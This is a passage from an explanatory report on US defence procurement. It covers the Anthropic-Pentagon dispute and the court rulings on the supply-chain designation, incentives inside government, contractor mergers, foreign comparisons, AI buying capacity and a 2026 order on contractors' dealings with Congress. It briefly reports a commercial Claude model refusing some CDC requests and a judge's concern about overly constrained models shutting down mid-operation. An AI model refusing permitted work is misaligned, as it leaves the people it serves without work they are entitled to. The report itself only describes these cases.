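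The restrictions existed only in the contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but it could not have stopped an operation. Anthropic's lack of access is a better answer to the fear of sabotage than to the fear that a model might refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version.

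The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a risk. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the evidence did not support such a claim. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

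On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

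Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply, but could not forbid contractors to do other business with Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

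Short-term profit does not explain Anthropic's position well. Dubach put government work at only about 2 per cent of its revenue, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It may have valued its reputation with civilian customers and with its own staff, whose opinions can matter a great deal to an AI company. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. Northrop Grumman depends so heavily on the US government that it could hardly refuse it.

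The two restrictions also raise different problems. Whether Claude can safely select targets is a factual question, and the seller may know more about it than the buyer. A fully informed Pentagon might accept the limit on targeting until the model improved. How much the government should surveil Americans is a question for the law, and no test can settle it. That gives the Pentagon a better claim to resist a supplier's veto on surveillance, although Anthropic's objection is that the law is out of date.

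Other suppliers have seen how a public disagreement can hurt a company, so they have less reason to volunteer doubts about their own models. In asking the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon could insist on deciding how it uses a model and still protect itself against suppliers withholding problems. It could require every AI supplier to hand over its test results for autonomous targeting, including the failures, and promise in the contract not to treat bad results as disloyalty.

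## The buyer's own power and incentives

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within months. A buyer with that much power bears some responsibility for what its suppliers do. Officials agreed to F-35 contracts that left out repair data, and they started paying for the Army's headset before deciding how well it had to perform. The main objection to blaming contractors is that they respond to terms that officials and legislators choose, so a different contractor would have behaved similarly.

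Firms also help to shape those terms by lobbying over them and deciding what to bid. Boeing, for example, chose the low price it offered for building a tanker.

The government has given conflicting accounts of who is at fault. According to Steptoe's *Defense contractors face increased enforcement risk and new restrictions of buybacks*, it claimed in its January 2026 order on shareholder payouts that traditional contractors put investor returns ahead of national defence. In its April order on fixed prices, it blamed the contracts instead. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price Contracting* (2026) quotes the administration's view that cost reimbursement had produced "weak performance incentives". If that view is right, the government could already have fixed the problem by changing its contracts.

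### Incentives inside government

Rogerson traced part of the problem to the order in which the government makes its decisions. A military service chooses a weapon's design early on, and Congress decides years later how many to buy. The service wants military capability and doesn't pay the bill, so it has reason to choose a more expensive design than Congress would. These figures are invented:

| Design | Price each | Number Congress buys | Total cost | Military value | Value minus cost |
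|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $50m | 100 | $5bn | $8bn | $3bn |
| Advanced | $100m | 80 | $8bn | $10bn | $2bn |

The service prefers the advanced aircraft, which is worth $2 billion more to it, although the country would do better with the plain one. By the time Congress votes, nobody has developed the plain aircraft, so Congress can only choose how many advanced ones to buy. The argument is weaker if the extra $3 billion comes out of the service's budget for other weapons, because the service then bears the cost too.

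Military services can resist buying the most capable design, at least when they want large numbers. The Air Force passed over Lockheed Martin's stealthier design for an uncrewed jet and bought simpler aircraft.

The military services also have an incentive to underestimate costs. As Bieler describes it, each service tries to expand its role, and its leaders have to persuade Congress to fund their programmes every year. An office that gives a low estimate is more likely to get the money. GAO reported in 2006 that over 40 per cent of the weapon programmes it analysed had cost overruns of more than 30 per cent or were at least a year late.

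Some overruns would occur even if every official were honest. Suppose ten programmes would each cost $10 billion, and their offices make honest estimates that vary by chance, with about two-thirds of them between $8 billion and $12 billion. If Congress funds the three programmes with the lowest estimates, those estimates will average about $7.9 billion. Each programme will still cost $10 billion, an overrun of about 27 per cent. Choosing programmes by estimated cost favours the offices that underestimated the most. The buyer could correct for this by adding a margin to every estimate, or by having the same independent team estimate all ten.

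Officials who make promises about a programme have usually left before it delivers. GAO found in 2007 that managers of major programmes stayed for about 17 months on average, less than half as long as Pentagon policy prescribed. At that rate, a programme that takes 12 years to deliver would have about eight managers. Each has good reason to avoid a delay now and little reason to buy technical drawings that will save money in 20 years. The services move officers often to give them wider experience and to stop them from becoming too close to a contractor.

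Legislators also want to protect local jobs, and although firms can encourage this by lobbying, it doesn't depend on them. In 2012 and 2013 Congress spent nearly half a billion dollars on upgraded Abrams tanks that the Army had said it did not need. General Dynamics does the work at a government-owned plant in Lima, Ohio. Supporters argued that closing the plant and reopening it later would cost more than keeping it busy, and Poland's order for 250 Abrams tanks in 2022 gave that argument some support. But members of Congress from Ohio had reason to make it whether or not it was right, because the plant provided jobs in their state.

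A presidential commission led by David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, reached a similar conclusion in 1986. It had examined scandals over absurdly priced spare parts, and Bieler quotes its finding that these problems were "seldom the result of fraud or dishonesty". The commission blamed an overregulated system that had developed over decades. Firms can still be at fault, because they can exploit a bad system without being dishonest, as TransDigm did with the threshold for cost data.

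### Consolidation since 1990

The government also helped create the small group of primes it now depends on. In 1993, at a dinner the industry later called "the last supper", William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, urged defence executives to merge their companies because the budget after the Cold War could not support them all. According to a 2022 Pentagon review, the number of aerospace and defence primes fell from 51 to 5. Many of the 51 survive as divisions of the remaining five, so those figures overstate the loss, but the divisions no longer bid against each other.

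*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) tests the usual complaint that mergers between defence contractors made weapons more expensive, using records of 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions between 1985 and 2001. The five largest firms' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000, mainly because of a series of large mergers. The study uses four of them: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments.

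A simple comparison of concentrated and unconcentrated markets would mislead, because a firm may dominate a market by being better than its rivals. Carril and Duggan instead used the fact that each merger affected some markets much more than others. They divided the Pentagon's purchases into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or medical services, and measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal firms score 0.1. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, then

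expected rise in concentration = 2 × a × b

The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta in 1995 shows how much the effect could vary:

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Expected rise | Actual rise the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.019 | 0.03 |

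The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta removed a real competitor in missiles and research, but not in guns and similar arms, because Martin Marietta was a big supplier of those and Lockheed sold almost none. If purchasing changed more in missiles and research than in guns and similar arms after 1995, the merger is a likely reason.

Consolidation among contractors changed how the government buys. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two firms with 10 per cent of the market each, which raises the Herfindahl index of concentration by 0.02, would increase the share of spending awarded without competition or after a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. The share spent through cost-plus contracts would rise by about 5 points, from an average of 15 per cent. One explanation is that a stronger firm can insist on terms that leave the risk with the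 government.

A fifth deal helps to rule out the possibility that firms merged because they already expected less competition in their markets, rather than the mergers reducing competition. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman agreed to merge in 1997, but abandoned the deal in 1998 after the Justice Department challenged it with the Pentagon's support. Non-competitive spending did not rise in the markets that this merger would have affected.

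### What happened to costs

Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. They looked at costs in three ways:

- Total spending fell in the markets where mergers had raised concentration most, compared with other markets.
- Officials modified contracts less often in those markets, and there were fewer terminations too, though that result was less certain. Changes after signing are a large part of the cost of procurement.
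- Among 194 major weapon programmes, the 118 run by firms that merged did not become more expensive than the other 76. The estimated effect on total cost was a rise of between 1 and 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

None of these measures is a price. The records omit how many missiles each contract bought, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought fewer. The programme figures are better, but their margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent. On a $10 billion programme, the upper end would be an extra $1.3 billion. The mergers may also have changed the prices of firms that did not merge, which the comparison would not detect.

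Carril and Duggan infer that the government's buying power held prices down. A firm that overcharges its main customer may lose the next contract. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. The mergers may also have made the firms more efficient, which would have offset any increase in profit margins. Or the firms may have kept prices steady and done less for the money, for example by cutting field tests. Carril and Duggan raise that possibility but did not have good enough data on quality to settle it.

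The mergers among defence contractors reduced competition and shifted risk to the taxpayer, but the best study of the period offers little support for the claim that they also made weapons much more expensive. The mergers may have done harm that contract records cannot measure, since Howell and colleagues found that the largest contractors' innovation declined relative to the private sector's as they merged.

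Consolidation has continued. The top five firms' share fell to 23.8 per cent in 2010 but was back at 30.2 per cent by 2016. United Technologies and Raytheon merged in 2020 to form what is now RTX. Lockheed Martin tried to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, one of the last American makers of large solid rocket motors, but gave up in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal.

### Why AI may be different

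A buyer's power comes from its ability to threaten a firm's future sales, so it depends on how much the firm expects to earn from them. Suppose a firm could overcharge the Pentagon by $20 million, with a 10 per cent chance of losing all its future profits from the government as a result. An established prime that expects $1 billion of those profits would be risking $100 million on average, so it should charge the fair price. An AI company that expects $50 million would be risking only $5 million, so it would gain by overcharging.

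Palantir depends on government work far more than Anthropic does, so the threat should work better on Palantir. Where the Pentagon can easily replace a supplier, as it did with Anthropic's models, competition can hold prices down even without buying power. The Pentagon is most exposed to a supplier that has many other customers and is hard to replace. Palantir is moving closer to that position as its commercial sales grow.

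The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that it can hurt a supplier in ways other than cancelling orders. But the Pentagon imposed the supply-chain designation in response to a public refusal. The designation would be an odd tool to use against a company that overcharged, and the courts are still deciding when the government may use it.

The major 1990s programmes that Carril and Duggan studied also had to send Congress regular cost reports, and a large overrun could lead to cancellation. Prototype agreements for AI carry no such requirement. Poor quality, the main gap in the study's evidence, is easier to hide in an AI model than in an aircraft. The study also covers years when budgets were mostly shrinking and officials had reason to bargain hard, whereas the Pentagon is now telling its offices to adopt AI quickly.

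Mergers have not been the main source of concentration in military AI so far. Palantir's position comes from a growing number of users and connected systems. Blocking mergers would not affect that position, but it could stop an established prime from buying a newer rival.

### State ownership in China and profit rules in Britain

State-owned arms makers can have misaligned incentives too. China's large weapons groups, such as the aircraft maker AVIC and the missile maker CASIC, belong to the state. Under pricing rules issued in 1996, the price of a military product was its approved cost plus a profit of 5 per cent of that cost. Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist who studies China's defence industry, has described this formula and the lack of competition between the groups as obstacles to innovation.

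The formula discourages cost-cutting, no matter who owns the firm. If a Chinese factory cuts the cost of a radar from 100 million yuan to 80 million, its profit falls from 5 million to 4 million once officials approve the lower cost. The formula resembles the percentage-of-cost fee that the US Congress banned in military contracts in 1940. Chinese officials have recognised the problem and experimented with target prices and negotiated terms since the 2010s.

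Britain sold its main weapons makers to private investors in the 1980s, but it regulates their profits on contracts awarded without competition. The current system dates from a 2014 law. Each year the Single Source Regulations Office uses the returns of comparable companies to recommend a baseline profit rate, and the government then sets the baseline. It has been around 8 per cent of cost in the mid-2020s. Officials can raise or lower it by up to a quarter depending on how much risk the firm takes, so a baseline of 8 per cent allows between 6 and 10 per cent before other adjustments. The firm must show that its costs are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable.

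Under both the British and Chinese formulas, a supplier with higher approved costs receives more. But a British firm can keep any saving on a fixed-price contract until the next negotiation, and the British regulator publishes its methods and collects reports on costs.

Results have been poor in some respects in both countries. Britain's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2021 that 13 of the Ministry of Defence's 20 largest programmes were a combined 21 years late. Some of them, such as the Ajax armoured vehicle, began with a competition, so profit regulation cannot explain the whole record. General Dynamics agreed to build 589 Ajax vehicles for a firm price of £5.5 billion. By the end of 2021 the ministry had paid £3.2 billion and received 26 vehicles, which it could not use because their noise and vibration were injuring soldiers. The ministry had written about 1,200 requirements for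 the vehicle, and the auditors criticised both the ministry and General Dynamics.

China has built warships and fighters quickly, which counts against criticism of state ownership, but their cost is largely secret. The best public evidence of problems is corruption. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled former defence minister Li Shangfu, who had earlier run the armed forces' weapons buying, for bribery. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenue of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent that year, as corruption cases led to delayed or cancelled contracts. State managers have no shareholders to pay, but they can still gain from larger budgets and from officials who owe them favours.

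China also buys much of its military AI from private firms. Researchers at Georgetown University examined nearly 3,000 award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. Most of the organisations that won at least two awards were companies with no declared state ownership, although state groups and research institutes remained the biggest winners.

The American navy offers a closer comparison, because public and private shipyards both overhaul its submarines. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office compared 25 years of overhauls of one class of attack submarine and found that they cost 31 per cent less on average in private yards. The public yards also handle urgent repairs for the fleet, which can interrupt planned work, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. Even so, this evidence seems to give little support for moving the work to state-owned firms. Ownership probably matters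 less than how the buyer sets prices and whether it can check the work.

### Whether the Pentagon can buy AI well

The Pentagon needs people who understand AI to check contractors' work, but official reviews have repeatedly found gaps in its workforce planning and purchasing practices. In 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not say how many such workers it had or needed. In January 2026 GAO reviewed AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. It found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from these purchases to apply to later ones, and recommended that they do so.

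Congress evidently thought the Pentagon still lacked a common way to judge AI models. In the defence act for 2026, it required the Pentagon to set up a team on the subject and to produce a department-wide framework for assessing models by June 2027. Many of the largest AI contracts will be several years old by then.

The Pentagon's strategy put speed first. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That may be feasible for a chatbot that drafts letters, but it leaves little time for trials of targeting software with soldiers, and the testing office has lost about half its civilian staff. Nearly all members of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists that solved software problems for the Pentagon, resigned in spring 2025.

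The Pentagon could save money by hiring more engineers who can evaluate AI software. Twenty engineers at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. If they negotiated 1 per cent off the nearly $1.3 billion ceiling of the Maven contract, they would save up to $13 million. They could also find out whether the software worked. Federal pay scales explain the shortage better than indifference does, because AI companies pay these engineers several times as much.

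The Pentagon's record includes some successes. The Air Force wrote the standard for connecting software to its uncrewed jets and kept several vendors in competition, which takes technical skill. The Army put separate managers in charge of the layers of its new command system. The Pentagon seems to buy AI best when its own engineers define how the parts fit together before companies get involved.

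### The November 2026 order on Congress

Congress is responsible for catching bad Pentagon purchases, and it learns much of what it knows from contractors. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the White House more control over what contractors tell Congress. Democrats had just won both chambers and were to take control in January. They had made government contracts a main target for investigation, especially Pentagon money going to companies linked with Trump's family, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

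Under the order, a contractor or subcontractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any request from Congress concerning its work or communications with the executive branch. It must also withhold any communications that the administration considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal deliberations confidential. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) reports that a firm that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones. The rules cover roughly 100,000 companies, plus their subcontractors. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) notes that agencies must consider these penalties but don't have to impose them.

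The administration gave two reasons. First, officials will share less with a contractor if they fear it will pass on what they say, and the White House warned that this would "deadlock critical government programs". Second, contractors may not know the government's position and may duplicate its work in answering Congress. The order also accuses congressional leaders of harassing private companies.

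The confidentiality argument has some merit. A company working on a secret programme may not know which of its emails reveal a decision the president has not yet made, and presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress. Asking contractors for notice would address much of this concern. The penalties go further, because they let the administration judge its own claim, at least until a court rules. Executive privilege has limits, but a dispute over it can last for years.

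The law scholar Tillipman (2026) argues in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* that the order makes firms choose between risking their business now and risking contempt proceedings later. *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) also warns of contempt. Most firms will probably obey the White House because the threat to their business is more immediate. A prime such as Lockheed Martin could not survive losing its government contracts. Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute it, and this administration is unlikely to prosecute a firm for following the president's order. A later administration might, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case.

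Companies selling AI have particular reason to worry about congressional investigations. In April, well before the election, The Government Contractor (2026) warned firms supporting the administration's work on surveillance, mass data analytics and AI that they faced a heightened, near-term risk of investigation, and advised them to hire lawyers before one began.

For military AI, the worst effect could be on Congress's access to test results. If a targeting model failed in snow, and both the company and the programme office preferred that Congress not find out, Congress could learn of it only by asking. A company's own test scores are not obviously privileged communications, so the order may not allow the White House to withhold them. But the company has to give notice of a request from Congress and coordinate its reply, and a cautious company will volunteer nothing. The White House budget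 office still has to write the detailed guidelines, which could make this better or worse.

Congress would then depend more on GAO, which is also the source of much of the public evidence on contractors' performance. It is unclear whether officials will treat GAO's questions to contractors as requests from Congress. In November Trump also chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to lead GAO for a 15-year term. Ueland has promised to conduct oversight of the administration.

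Congress can protect its access to test results without waiting for the courts. It could refuse to fund an AI system unless the contract requires the company to send the results, including failures, directly to the defence committees. The company could then hand them over as a routine contract delivery, and would not have to choose between obeying the White House and complying with a subpoena.
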